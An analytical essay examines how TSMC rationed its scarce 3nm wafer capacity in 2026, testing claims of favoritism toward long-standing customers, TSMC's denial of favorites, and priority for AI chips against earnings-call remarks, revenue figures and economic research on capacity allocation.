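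TSMC could end up serving mostly old customers, and seem to latecomers to prefer them, without ranking anyone. In January 2026, TechNode cited chipmakers who said TSMC had temporarily stopped taking on new 3nm projects because existing orders had filled its 3nm capacity, and was encouraging customers in the early stages of planning to consider 2nm instead. A rule like this applies to every new project, whoever proposes it, but it protects companies that already have 3nm chips in production, most of which began planning with TSMC years earlier.

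### Whether "loyal" only means "large"

Nvidia is an imperfect example of a loyal customer. According to the older SemiAnalysis article, Nvidia switched opportunistically between TSMC and Samsung, so it did not receive the same terms as TSMC's more constant customers. It had to prepay billions of dollars to secure 5nm wafers and packaging, while three other customers did not. SemiAnalysis attributed much of this to Nvidia's rapid growth at TSMC after leaving Samsung. Nvidia reported $1.64 billion in advance payments to suppliers in a single quarter.

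TSMC makes the main processors of both Apple and Nvidia, but even in 2026 neither company was loyal in the sense of buying only from TSMC. Four days before its March article, DigiTimes ran an explainer on why Samsung makes the Groq LPU, a chip that Nvidia sells for running AI models. Wccftech lists Apple among Samsung Foundry's clients.

Nvidia can still reasonably be called loyal, because loyalty in business can mean years of joint planning and large repeat orders, and Nvidia has given TSMC both since it came back. The prepayments fit this reading, because TSMC required them on the grounds that Nvidia had not been a constant customer, when it could have asked every customer of that size for a deposit. SemiAnalysis's second explanation, Nvidia's rapid growth, would fit a rule based on size and risk equally well.

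Much of the business case also depends on size. A small company may have bought from TSMC for thirty years and forecast its demand perfectly, but it cannot fill a new fab or absorb the cost of an immature node. TSMC has most reason to protect customers that are both long-standing and large. Apple and Nvidia fit both descriptions, so their success in getting capacity cannot show whether the length of the relationship or the size of the customer mattered.

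A large share of the output also doesn't prove that a customer came first. Suppose TSMC has 70,000 wafers and receives requests for 100,000, of which 40,000 are from one big customer and 6,000 each are from ten smaller ones. If TSMC cuts every request by 30 percent, the big customer gets 28,000 wafers and the others get 4,200 each, so the big customer dominates the node without special treatment. If TSMC instead gives the big customer 36,000, or 90 percent of its request, the others get 3,400 each, or 57 percent. The preference appears in the percentage of each request that TSMC fills, which outsiders don't see. Chen's report that Nvidia and Apple dominate TSMC's capacity is consistent with both cases.

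It would help more to compare customers that are either long-standing or large, but not both. If TSMC favors long-term customers, an old customer with modest orders should receive about as large a share of its request as Apple does, and a new customer with a very large order should wait. If TSMC favors large customers, the new one should do better. The comparison should use the volumes that customers committed to before the shortage, because customers inflate their requests during it. Contract terms would also be useful. If TSMC asked new customers for deposits but not old ones of the same size, that would be evidence that it favors long-term customers.

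MediaTek and Qualcomm are large, established TSMC customers whose main business is phone chips. DigiTimes's *雲端AI擠壓2奈米產能版圖 聯發科、高通更多手機SoC讓位？* (2026) reported in July that phone-chip makers had moved their flagship products to 2nm mainly to avoid the crowded 3nm node. Customers with guaranteed 3nm wafers would have had less reason to move, so being large, established customers does not seem to have made the two companies confident of their 3nm supply. This evidence is only partial, because they did get capacity on 2nm, TSMC's newest node, which suggests that TSMC had not abandoned them.

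Chen's September report also says that Annapurna, Amazon's chip design unit, received more 3nm capacity after Amazon expanded its tape-outs of AI chips. Chen links the increase to the new designs, not to how long Amazon has been a customer. This is consistent with TSMC favoring companies that have finished AI designs, regardless of their history with it.

Even Apple, which has the best claim to being both a loyal and a large customer, did not get all the capacity it wanted. Liu (2026) reported in *Apple says advanced-node capacity tightens amid 2nm race* that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, called the shortage of advanced capacity for its mobile processors the biggest limit on the company's expansion. Any priority Apple had can only have meant a smaller cut than other customers took.

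## TSMC's answer that it has no favorites

On April 16, 2026, three weeks after the DigiTimes article, Wei told investors that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". In TSMC's transcript, this comes at the end of his prepared remarks on 3nm expansion, just after he says that TSMC is doing everything it can to support customers "across all platforms". TSMC uses "platforms" to mean product categories such as phones, cars and high-performance computing (HPC), which includes AI chips.

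Wei did not mention any report, by DigiTimes or anyone else. The timing suggests he was responding to press coverage, but customers were complaining too. On the same call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan said TSMC's customers seemed to be telling everybody that wafers were still their biggest constraint. DigiTimes took Wei's remark as a denial and covered it in Chen's *TSMC chairman C.C. Wei denies customer favoritism regarding tight 1Q26 capacity*.

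Companies check prepared remarks carefully because investors can sue over false statements. This risk makes an outright lie unlikely, but it also gave TSMC a reason to choose wording that would be hard to prove false. Wei did not say what rule TSMC uses instead of favoritism, and none of the eight analysts who asked questions that day brought it up.

### How TSMC plans its capacity

TSMC has said much more about how it decides what to build. Wei said on the July call that the company studies its customers' product plans and also assesses demand from the top down and from the bottom up. He did not explain the terms, but in business forecasting, bottom-up usually means adding up what each customer expects to buy, while top-down usually means starting from the whole market, such as cloud companies' planned spending on data centers, and estimating how many chips it will require.

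The two methods can produce very different results. Suppose a cloud company plans to buy 100,000 accelerators, and two chip designers each expect to win the whole order. Even if both designers forecast honestly, their forecasts add up to 200,000 accelerators, twice what the cloud company will buy.

TSMC checks data centers to make sure that its chips "will not be put in inventory", as Wei said in July. The checks include the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reports that TSMC also considers the cloud companies' finances.

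Wei does not present these checks as reliable. At the June 4 shareholders' meeting, he brought up TSMC's talks with its customers' customers, but answered the idea that these were sure to work with "才怪！" (roughly, "as if!"), because nobody can predict AI demand exactly (高, 2026, *台積電又被抓出來講！魏哲家揭AI晶片荒真相 4大瓶頸「到處都是」*).

All of this is about how much capacity to build, but that is connected to the dispute over who gets the wafers when there are too few. TSMC sizes a fab to fit the plans that particular customers have shown it, and those customers will expect to get the wafers. In July, for example, Wei said that the additional fabs in Arizona would support demand from "our leading US customers". A company that was missing from the forecasts when TSMC sized a fab depends on other customers taking less.

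The data center checks could affect allocation too. It would make sense for TSMC to supply a customer whose data center is ready before one whose accelerators would wait a year for electricity, but TSMC has not said that it does this. An analyst asked in October how the company would adjust its allocation if shortages of power, memory or money held AI back, according to the transcript in 张's report. TSMC replied that it already includes such limits in its capacity planning, 박 reports. That answer does not explain what happens to the wafers of a customer whose data center is late.

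### Balancing processors and accelerators

Wei came closer to describing how TSMC allocates capacity in July, when a Citigroup analyst asked about the growth of different kinds of AI chips. He gave no figures, but according to TSMC's transcript he said that all of them use the same leading-edge technologies and that TSMC was "working with our customers to allocate the wafer, the supply" to balance the ratio of CPUs, GPUs and XPUs. CPUs are general-purpose processors, GPUs are the kind of accelerator that Nvidia and AMD sell, and XPU is a loose trade term that usually covers the accelerators cloud companies design for themselves.

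TSMC has a practical reason to balance its production of accelerators and CPUs. Accelerators need CPUs to prepare their data and coordinate their work, so if TSMC made too few CPUs for the accelerators it produced, some accelerators would go unused.

Wei may only have meant that TSMC helps each customer divide its own wafers. Nvidia, for example, has to decide how many of its wafers to use for Rubin accelerators and how many for the Vera processors that go with them, and no other company loses anything when it does. But Wei may also have meant that TSMC moves wafers from one company to another. His mention of both GPUs and XPUs suggests this, because Nvidia and AMD sell GPUs while Google and Amazon design XPUs, so shifting wafers between the two would largely mean shifting them between companies.

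If TSMC does this, it is judging which chips are needed most. It could do so without liking one customer more than another, but the practice would be hard to reconcile with a promise not to "pick-and-choose". Wei was speaking in answer to a broad question, though, and may not have had allocation between companies in mind.

### Why a foundry would avoid having favorites

TSMC has good reason to treat its customers fairly, because many of them compete with one another. Apple's phones compete with phones that use Qualcomm and MediaTek chips, and Nvidia's accelerators compete with AMD's and Google's. All of these companies show TSMC their secret plans years in advance. If AMD believed TSMC would use scarce wafers to help Nvidia, AMD would have reason to share less and start designing for another foundry.

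Samsung and Intel are in a weaker position than TSMC because each sells products that compete with those of potential foundry customers. TSMC would lose part of this advantage if it favored some customers over others. DigiTimes reports that at the June meeting Wei listed customer trust as one of TSMC's core strengths, along with its technology and production efficiency.

TSMC has also stayed out of investing in the companies that buy its customers' AI chips. A foundry that owned part of an AI company would profit from sending wafers to that company's chip supplier. In July, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research noted that some of TSMC's customers were making such investments and asked whether TSMC was considering the same. Wei said that so far it was not.

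Customers who feel badly treated can take future products elsewhere. In April, Hariharan brought up Tesla's deal with Samsung and suggested that TSMC was losing such business mostly because its capacity was tight. Wei did not dispute this. He answered that new fabs take years, and that Tesla and Intel were still customers even though they were competitors. TSMC's work for Intel is a fairly good sign of neutrality, since few companies would give TSMC more reason to withhold wafers. But it shows only that Intel gets some wafers, not what share of its request TSMC fills.

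New customers are also valuable, because a foundry with only a few large buyers would have a weak bargaining position. Fontanelli said in July that TSMC seemed to depend on its five largest customers more than ever. Wei replied that he was not concerned, and said that some customers were growing very fast and that there were "a lot of new players in the AI industry". If TSMC kept its scarce wafers for old customers, the new ones would struggle to grow quickly.

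However, Wei gave no names or volumes, and TSMC could take on new customers while giving them only a tenth of what they asked for. If concentration really doesn't concern him, TSMC also has less reason to help newcomers for the sake of a broader customer base. TSMC's disclosures don't settle the matter. The combined revenue share of Customers A and B rose slightly, from 34 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025, but the figures end before the worst of the 3nm shortage and leave out the other three customers in Fontanelli's top five.

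The threat of losing customers is also limited for the next few years, because moving a design to another foundry is slow and TSMC's customers know it. Supply chain sources cited in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) thought the October call mattered most for how openly TSMC asserted its bargaining power. Still, Wei seems to feel pressure from customers. 高 reports that in June he denied TSMC was holding back capacity and said he was pushing supply as hard as he could because otherwise customers would turn on him.

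But customers differ in how much pressure they can apply. Losing Customer A or Customer B would cost TSMC between a sixth and a fifth of its revenue, while losing a small chip designer would barely affect it. A foundry afraid of losing customers has the most reason to please its largest ones, so the argument that competition keeps TSMC from having favorites also explains why it might have some.

Trust does not fully solve this problem either, because customers cannot see one another's allocations. Favoritism would damage TSMC's reputation only if it were large enough for rivals to notice, for instance if the favored company shipped far more chips than its market position seemed to justify.

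### What "no favorites" can mean

Whether Wei's statement is true depends on what he meant by it. He could have meant equal shares, equal rules or no personal preference.

*Equal shares* would mean that TSMC fills the same percentage of every customer's request. A disappointed customer would probably like "no favorites" to mean this, but Wei has never described such a system. TSMC is not using equal shares if it moves wafers between companies to balance CPUs, GPUs and XPUs.

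*Equal rules* would mean that TSMC applies the same conditions to every customer, whatever the results. One such rule would be to honor early commitments first and then divide what is left. This would fit well with how TSMC plans capacity, although the company has not confirmed doing this.

*No personal preference* is the weakest of the three. It would mean only that TSMC decides on business grounds, not out of friendship or gratitude. TSMC could then give Apple and Nvidia everything they asked for because they are its most valuable customers, and still say it has no favorites.

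Applying the same rule to every customer can still produce very unequal shares. Suppose TSMC can make 100,000 wafers a month. Established customers committed to 80,000 of them two years ago and now want 110,000. Newcomers committed to 5,000 and now want 40,000. Under the commitment rule, TSMC first supplies the 85,000 wafers that customers committed to early, then divides the remaining 15,000 in proportion to each group's unmet demand.

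| | Established customers | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Early commitment | 80,000 | 5,000 |
| Current request | 110,000 | 40,000 |
| Received under equal shares | 73,300 (67%) | 26,700 (67%) |
| Received when early commitments come first | 86,900 (79%) | 13,100 (33%) |

The commitment rule doesn't depend on a customer's name or history, but it fills 79 percent of the established customers' requests and only 33 percent of the newcomers'. DigiTimes's report that core clients were coming first and Wei's assurance to investors that TSMC was treating everyone alike can therefore both be correct. The pause on new 3nm projects that TechNode reported in January would be another rule of this kind.

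Choosing a rule can itself be a kind of favoritism. TSMC knows which companies made large commitments two years ago, and so which ones will gain if those commitments come first. But the rule has a reasonable purpose, because it rewards the early commitments TSMC relies on when it builds fabs.

A better test is whether TSMC applies the rule when it hurts an important customer. Under equal rules, a late request from Apple for more wafers would wait in the same queue as everyone else's. Tim Cook's complaint about the shortage of advanced capacity is some evidence that this happened, but it is not known when Apple asked for those wafers.

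### Why outsiders cannot check

Wei's later statements do not make clear which meaning he intended. In July, he repeated much of the April passage on 3nm expansion, including the promise to do everything possible for "all our customers", but he left out "across all platforms" and the sentence about favorites. In 张's transcript of the October remarks, the same passage ends with Wei saying that TSMC does not want to leave business for others. These changes are weak evidence of what he meant, since he may simply have felt that one denial was enough.

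To test whether TSMC applies the same rules to all customers, an outsider would need the dates and terms of each commitment, as well as the requests and deliveries, which TSMC does not disclose. On the April call, in response to a question about the LPU, the Nvidia chip that Samsung makes, TSMC's head of investor relations, Jeff Su, said that the company typically does not comment on specific customers or products. Wei then answered anyway, saying that TSMC was working with the customer on the next generation. TSMC therefore makes exceptions, and it may be more willing to do so when the news is good.

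There are legitimate reasons for the secrecy. If AMD knew how many wafers Nvidia was getting, it could estimate how many accelerators Nvidia could sell the next year. An auditor bound to confidentiality could avoid this problem by publishing only the percentage of early commitments that TSMC had filled for large and small customers, or for old and new ones. If TSMC had filled 95 percent for one group and 60 percent for the other, it would be hard to argue that the same rules applied to both.

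## The view that AI chips come first, whoever orders them

On March 12, 2026, two weeks before the DigiTimes article, SemiAnalysis published a different account of who was getting 3nm wafers. Chiam and colleagues wrote that AI infrastructure customers were "receiving clear priority over consumer electronics". If they are right, a chip's purpose matters more than how long its designer has been buying from TSMC.

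Proponents of this view argue that the shortage makes TSMC a "kingmaker" among its customers. AI accelerators use larger chips and more complex packaging, so they sell for more. AI is also by far the main source of TSMC's growth, and its buyers make commitments that let TSMC see demand years ahead, while the phone and PC markets are saturated. They conclude that TSMC serves AI first, and that other customers may have to keep old products on sale for longer or move straight to 2nm.

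### How well the premises hold up

The growth claim is the best documented. On its January call, TSMC said AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue. It expected that revenue to grow by more than 50 percent a year until 2029 and to contribute more to total growth than anything else. In April, Wei said TSMC was adding 3nm fabs because of AI demand. These statements are good evidence that AI demand determines what TSMC builds, but weaker evidence about who gets wafers from existing fabs.

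Price is a reason to put AI chips first only if they bring TSMC more money per wafer, through either higher wafer prices or packaging. A large chip costs more than a small one, but it also uses more of the wafer. If two customers pay the same price per wafer, TSMC earns no more from a wafer of large chips than from a wafer of small ones.

Packaging adds a lot to TSMC's revenue from AI customers. Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Apple-TSMC*, another SemiAnalysis report, estimate that packaging accounted for about $3.5 billion, or about 15 percent, of the $24 billion Apple spent at TSMC in 2025. They give two figures for CoWoS revenue that year, $8.4 billion and $9.6 billion. If nearly all of it came from accelerators, packaging made up between 28 and 45 percent of TSMC's revenue from accelerators, depending on whether its accelerator figure already includes packaging. But when Wei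 welcomed packaging competitors in July, he said they would help TSMC sell more wafers. He would be unlikely to say this if packaging revenue were TSMC's main reason for preferring AI customers.

TSMC does not publish profit margins by type of customer. It said that 3nm's margin would catch up with the company average in the second half of 2026, when AI chips were taking over the node's capacity. But margins usually improve as a node ages, so the change of customers may explain little of the increase.

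AI companies have agreed to buy large amounts of computing power, as Chiam and colleagues point out, but these commitments don't set them apart from Apple. In January, Wei said that cloud companies were asking TSMC for capacity directly, but also that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. Apple's orders, by contrast, were known to be steady. Kundojjala and colleagues write that TSMC knew them three years in advance and could plan its spending as confidently as a utility company.

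As for saturation, Wei agreed in January that phone and PC sales would barely grow in 2026. But TSMC mostly makes chips for expensive phones, and its smartphone revenue still rose 11 percent in 2025. Revenue from HPC, which includes AI chips, rose 48 percent.

Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would still be an inference. Chiam and colleagues estimate AI's share of N3 output but do not report what percentage of AI customers' or phone makers' requests TSMC filled. AI's share can rise even if TSMC gives AI customers no priority. Suppose AI customers and other customers each want 50,000 wafers, and TSMC can make all 100,000. A year later it can make 120,000, but AI customers want 115,000 and the others want 45,000. If TSMC fills 75 percent of every request, AI's share still rises from 50 to 72 percent.

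Chiam and colleagues also describe phones as a possible "release valve", since weak phone sales could free wafers for AI without TSMC putting any customer first. News coverage blurred the difference between freed capacity and priority. The Decoder, for example, ran the headline *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. But SemiAnalysis still attributed about 40 percent of 3nm output in 2026 to other uses, and TSMC's most advanced lines were by then making 2nm chips, many of them for phones.

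### Whether accelerators come before other processors

Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's chief executive, agreed in a March interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that TSMC earns higher margins on HPC than on phone chips, because its lead over competitors is larger in HPC. But he said TSMC would rather give wafers to server processors than to accelerators.

Patel's example was Amazon, which uses 3nm both for Trainium3 and for Graviton, its general-purpose server processor. He said TSMC is "much more excited" to supply Graviton because it sees processors as a steadier business. He said TSMC also favors AMD's processors over its GPUs. In his view, a cautious company serves the stable market first and gives what is left to the fast-growing one, which might shrink again.

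This conflicts with part of his own firm's March article, which gives fast growth as a reason to put AI customers first, while he gives it in the interview as a reason to put accelerators second. Both could be true if TSMC ranks server processors first, accelerators next and phones last. But growth alone can't explain that order, because phones were also a slow and fairly steady business until memory prices rose. Higher margins on server chips might explain it better.

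Patel also did not think TSMC treated all accelerators alike. He said Nvidia secured so much capacity because it committed to non-cancellable orders much earlier than Google or Amazon, some of whose chips were running late. When Google asked for more TPUs toward the end of 2025, TSMC replied, in Patel's paraphrase, that it was sold out and could perhaps provide 5 to 10 percent more for 2026. Patel described part of this history as a narrative he had built from data on wafer orders and data centers, so it is his reconstruction rather than a record of what TSMC told Google.

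If he is right, though, "whoever orders them" is too strong. Google's TPUs do much the same work as Nvidia's GPUs, and Google is a large, well-known buyer, yet it had to wait because it asked late. TechNode's *TSMC faces broad 3nm capacity shortage, fueling supply chain battle* (2026) describes leading GPU designers and cloud companies as scrambling for orders. AI customers could be short of wafers and still be ahead of phone makers, but having an AI chip clearly did not guarantee a company all the wafers it wanted.

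The problem is larger in SemiAnalysis's forecasts for 2027. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel recalled that they gave Nvidia more than 70 percent of N3 capacity. The March article gives all AI chips 86 percent, which would leave about 16 percent for the AI chips of Google, Amazon, AMD, Meta and others. That looks at least as much like a preference for Nvidia as a preference for AI, though it could reflect how much each company wants.

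The forecasts also change quickly. In January, Kundojjala and colleagues expected Nvidia to use more N3 wafers than Apple by the last quarter of 2027. That forecast fits the March figures only if Nvidia overtakes Apple well before then.

### What TSMC's revenue can show

TSMC's own accounts give firmer numbers, although they do not separate AI from everything else. Over the first three quarters of 2026, HPC rose from 61 to 66 to 68 percent of revenue, while smartphones fell from 26 to 22 to 21 percent. The table converts these shares into dollars and adds the two preceding quarters. The 2026 figures come from TSMC's calls and, for the third quarter, from 郑. The shares for the third quarter of 2025 come from TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history*.

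| Quarter | HPC share | HPC revenue | Smartphone share | Smartphone revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 57% | $18.9 billion | 30% | $9.9 billion |
| Fourth, 2025 | 55% | $18.5 billion | 32% | $10.8 billion |
| First, 2026 | 61% | $21.9 billion | 26% | $9.3 billion |
| Second, 2026 | 66% | $26.5 billion | 22% | $8.8 billion |
| Third, 2026 | 68% | $31.8 billion | 21% | $9.8 billion |

Smartphones' share of TSMC's revenue fell by almost a third in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but TSMC earned about as much from them that quarter as it had a year earlier. The share fell because HPC revenue grew by about $13 billion, nearly all of TSMC's growth. These figures support SemiAnalysis's claim about where the growth comes from, but they do not show that TSMC took business away from phone makers to make room for AI.

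Part of the decline early in the year was seasonal. Apple launches its main phones in the autumn, so TSMC sells more phone chips in the second half of the year than in the first. An older SemiAnalysis article reported that Apple could raise and lower its capacity during the year, apparently without paying a penalty. Phone revenue may therefore drop in the first quarter because Apple chooses to order less.

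Smartphone revenue usually rises in summer, but the season can't explain the whole change. TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) reports that smartphone revenue rose 19 percent in that quarter while HPC revenue stayed flat. In the same quarter a year later, smartphone revenue rose only 10 percent while HPC revenue rose 22 percent, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*.

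Weak demand is one possible reason the smartphone share fell. TSMC still described consumer markets as "challenged" in July, and the share falls when phone makers order fewer chips, just as it would if TSMC cut their allocation. Wei's remarks about strong sales of high-end phones suggest the effect on 3nm was limited, but he did not give numbers.

The shares also cover all of TSMC's nodes, so HPC revenue includes Nvidia's 5nm Blackwell and smartphone revenue includes the new 2nm chips. A rough calculation can separate out 2nm, which brought in 8 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or at most $3.7 billion, and almost nothing a year earlier. Patel expected Apple to take most of the year's 2nm output. If phones accounted for between half and all of 2nm revenue, TSMC's phone revenue from 3nm and older nodes was $6 billion to $8 billion, down from $9.9 billion a year earlier.

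Phones were therefore probably using noticeably less 3nm capacity, as one would expect if SemiAnalysis is right. But phone makers had already planned to move to 2nm, though Chiam and colleagues think the shortage sped up the move. Revenue figures can't show whether a phone maker left 3nm on schedule or because it could not get wafers.

Finally, HPC includes more than AI. It accounted for 58 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, but AI accelerators brought in less than a third of that. The rest included server processors, network chips and PC processors. TSMC also counts Apple's chips for Macs and tablets as HPC. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple spent $4.9 billion in 2025 on its M-series chips, used in both, or about 7 percent of TSMC's HPC revenue. If TSMC moved wafers from iPhones to Macs, its accounts would show HPC gaining on smartphones, even though no AI company had gained.

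### Apple, Nvidia and newcomers

The two views differ most clearly over Apple. Apple accounted for about a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and Kundojjala and colleagues write that it has taken more than half of the output at the launch of every major node since 20nm, which went into iPhones in 2014. If TSMC puts long-term customers first, it should protect Apple's supply of 3nm wafers. If it puts AI chips first, Apple should be among the customers that lose out, because most of its chips go into phones and computers.

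Patel's prediction lies between the two. He thinks TSMC may give Apple slightly less than it orders and eventually ask it to pay in advance, as AI customers do, but he does not expect TSMC to push Apple out. In his view, Apple matters less to TSMC each year because its business is growing more slowly than TSMC's spending.

Apple's share of a node is a poor measure of this because some nodes suit its products better than others. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple to take less than half of the 2nm family, partly because that family includes A16, which TSMC designed for HPC and which phones will not use. They expect Apple's share to recover to 67 percent on the following node, A14, which is meant for both HPC and phones. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider®–Apple, Nvidia, and TSMC*, notes that in April TSMC split its plans for future processes into one path for mobile chips and another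 for AI and HPC. TSMC would have little reason to keep developing processes for phone customers if it had decided to neglect them.

A new company with an AI accelerator is the opposite case, because it has no history with TSMC. It should get 3nm capacity early if AI chips come first, and wait if long-term customers do. TechNode reported in January 2026 that TSMC had paused new 3nm projects. Its sources said that AI chips and flagship phone processors had together filled the node, and they mentioned no exception for new AI designs. If AI chips came first whoever ordered them, TSMC would probably have kept accepting new accelerators and made phone makers wait. The pause is limited evidence against that view, though, because a project started then would not have needed many wafers that year.

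Nvidia's allocation can't show whether TSMC favors long-term customers or AI chips, because Nvidia is a long-term customer that sells AI chips. Under either view, Nvidia should get most of the capacity it asks for, and it would be evidence against both if it didn't.

Comparing two chips from the same customer, such as Amazon's Graviton and Trainium3, is more useful because the customer's history is the same for both. If TSMC is keener to supply Graviton than Trainium3, as Patel says, then the type of chip matters, but accelerators don't come first. Chen's September report in DigiTimes suggests the opposite, since it links Amazon's additional 3nm capacity to its new AI designs. Neither source gives the number of wafers Amazon requested or received for each chip.

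TSMC may also use both criteria, as DigiTimes implied by putting "AI, core clients" in its headline. It could supply long-term customers with roughly what they bought before and give most of its additional capacity to AI. Phone revenue would then stay about level while HPC accounted for nearly all the growth, as happened between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. But this would also have happened if phone makers had not wanted more capacity.

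## Ways to ration capacity, and what each view predicts

A foundry with more orders than it can fill has to divide its wafers by some rule, even an unwritten one. Operations researchers have studied such rules since the 1990s, often using the example of carmakers dividing popular models among dealers. Their work shows who gets what under each rule and how customers change their orders in response.

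Suppose a foundry can make 100 wafers. Customer A bought 60 last year and needs 60 again. Customer B bought 30 and now needs 50. Customer C is new and needs 40. Together they need 150. The table shows how many wafers each customer gets under four rules, and what percentage of its need that covers.

| Rule | A (needs 60) | B (needs 50) | C (needs 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 33.3 (56%) | 33.3 (67%) | 33.3 (83%) |
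| In proportion to orders | 40 (67%) | 33.3 (67%) | 26.7 (67%) |
| Past purchases first | 60 (100%) | 33.3 (67%) | 6.7 (17%) |
| Most valuable use first | 10 (17%) | 50 (100%) | 40 (100%) |

Under "equal amounts", every customer gets the same number of wafers, while the proportional rule fills the same percentage of every order. Under "past purchases first", the foundry gives A 60 wafers and B 30, then splits the remaining 10 in proportion to unmet need. The last row assumes that the foundry ranks C's chips above B's and B's above A's.

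B gets 33.3 wafers under three of the four rules, so it could not tell from its delivery alone which of the three the foundry had used. A chip designer whose order TSMC cut by a third would be in the same position.

The foundry could also raise its price until customers wanted only 100 wafers. The table leaves this out because the result depends on how much each customer would pay.

### Why customers order more than they need

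The proportional rule rewards customers for exaggerating their orders. If C orders 80 wafers instead of 40, total orders rise to 190 and C receives 42, slightly more than it needs. A and B get only 53 percent of what they need. If they double their orders too, all three receive the amounts in the table again, but the foundry has orders for 300 wafers from customers who need 150.

The orders can keep rising because the customers need more than the foundry can make, so at least one of them is always short and can get more by ordering more. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) shows that this game may have no Nash equilibrium, meaning no set of orders that every customer would keep, given what the others ordered. A customer can then justify ordering any amount above its need. If the foundry instead allocates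 equal amounts, there is always exactly one equilibrium, in which customers order what they need. For example, C would get 33.3 wafers whether it ordered 40 or 400.

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, studied buyers who do not know how much the supplier will be able to make. In their model, identical retailers place orders before they know their own sales, and the supplier rations in proportion to orders if it cannot fill them all. With no risk of rationing, each retailer would order the quantity z′ that satisfies

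Φ(z′) = p / (p + h)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that demand is no greater than z, p is the cost of being one unit short, and h is the cost of having one unit left over. If a missing unit costs three times as much as a leftover one, the retailer orders enough to cover demand 75 percent of the time.

Lee and colleagues proved that the equilibrium order under rationing is never smaller than z′, and that it is strictly larger if the probability distributions of demand and of the supplier's output are strictly increasing. The theorem does not quantify the difference. Retailers inflate their orders only when they expect a shortage, so orders vary more than demand does. This inflation is one cause of what the paper calls the "bullwhip effect".

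The same thing can happen at each stage of a supply chain. A cloud company that expects Nvidia to ration accelerators has a reason to order more than it needs, and Nvidia may then use those orders to decide how many wafers to request from TSMC.

*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), a companion article for managers by the same three researchers, describes what happened when Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer. Orders surged, and managers could not tell how many were real. When the company lifted the limits, many resellers canceled their orders, and the excess inventory and unnecessary capacity cost the company millions of dollars. In the 1980s, computer makers that feared a shortage of memory chips ordered the same chips from several suppliers and canceled the duplicates after the first delivery.

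TSMC's customers can't easily place duplicate orders, because each design fits only one foundry's process. Firm orders also make exaggeration risky. If C commits to 80 wafers and the shortage ends, it still has to pay for all 80. Inflating a forecast is much less risky, so TSMC's customers probably exaggerate more in their forecasts than in their purchase commitments.

### Wei's remark about the truth

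Wei blames ambition rather than dishonesty for the excess in his customers' forecasts. He said on TSMC's July call that "all the truth together is not a truth". If he is right, a customer like C forecasts 80 because it expects to sell 80, whereas in the rationing models it orders 80 while expecting to sell 40.

TSMC would see the same number in both cases until supply improved. If C had deliberately inflated its order, it would then cut it at once, as Hewlett-Packard's resellers did. If C had been overoptimistic, it would keep the order until its sales disappointed. Wei was speaking publicly about his own customers, so he had good reason to choose the kinder explanation. Orders probably include both kinds of excess.

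An allocation rule that doesn't depend on order size would remove customers' reason to exaggerate, but it would not make an optimistic customer's forecast more accurate. TSMC's checks on data centers can help with both exaggeration and excessive optimism. Lee and colleagues similarly advise suppliers to look at sales further down the chain and treat orders with caution.

Inflated orders are also weak evidence that TSMC built too little, even when they far exceed capacity. *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999), by Cachon and Lariviere, shows that a supplier may build more capacity under an allocation rule that customers can manipulate than under one that leads them to order honestly. Its capacity will still look far too small compared with the orders it receives.

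The same paper finds that no rule that makes retailers order honestly also maximizes their total profit. Switching to such a rule can even leave the supplier and the retailers worse off. The example suggests why, since giving A, B and C equal amounts would make them order honestly, but the foundry would be ignoring what it had learned about who needed the most wafers.

*Equilibrium Analysis of Capacity Allocation with Demand Competition* (Zhixin Liu, 2012) shows that even dividing capacity equally can fail to prevent inflated orders when customers compete for the same buyers. When capacity is short, any extra unit one retailer gets comes from its rival. The total on sale stays the same, so the extra unit does not lower the market price, and the smaller retailer may order more than it would if supply were unlimited. Many of TSMC's customers are direct rivals, so they may have this additional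 reason to ask for too much.

### Rewarding past purchases

Carmakers call allocation by past sales "turn-and-earn", because a dealer earns its next car by selling, or turning, one now. Lee and colleagues recommend such rules as a remedy for inflated orders. In the example, ordering 80 wafers instead of 40 would raise C's allocation only from 6.7 to 8.

But customers can behave strategically under turn-and-earn by buying more before a shortage. *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) models a supplier with a fixed price and capacity and two retailers in separate markets. Demand is low in the first period and may be high in the second. Under a fixed equal split, each retailer can count on half the capacity. Under turn-and-earn, the supplier reserves extra capacity for the retailer that sold more in the first period, equal to the difference in sales, and splits the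 rest evenly. With a capacity of 100 and first-period sales of 40 and 30, the retailer that sold more can count on 55 units and the other on 45.

Cachon and Lariviere proved that, for any given price and capacity, turn-and-earn leaves the supplier's profit the same or higher and the retailers' profits the same or lower. Both retailers sell more than they would like in the slow period to protect their future allocation, but because both do it, neither gains an advantage over the other.

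The result changes if the supplier can also choose its price and capacity, because it may build more or charge less. In 36 numerical cases, turn-and-earn raised the supplier's profit in 19 and the retailers' profits in four. It lowered the combined profit of the supplier and retailers in three.

This gives TSMC another possible reason to serve long-term customers first. If customers believe that buying in a weak year will earn them wafers in the next shortage, they will help fill TSMC's fabs when business is slow. But Cachon and Lariviere found that when capacity is so tight that the supplier sells out in both periods, turn-and-earn doesn't benefit the supplier and can still hurt the retailers. In 2026 TSMC could sell every 3nm wafer it made without rewarding past purchases, so any benefit would have to come in a later slump.

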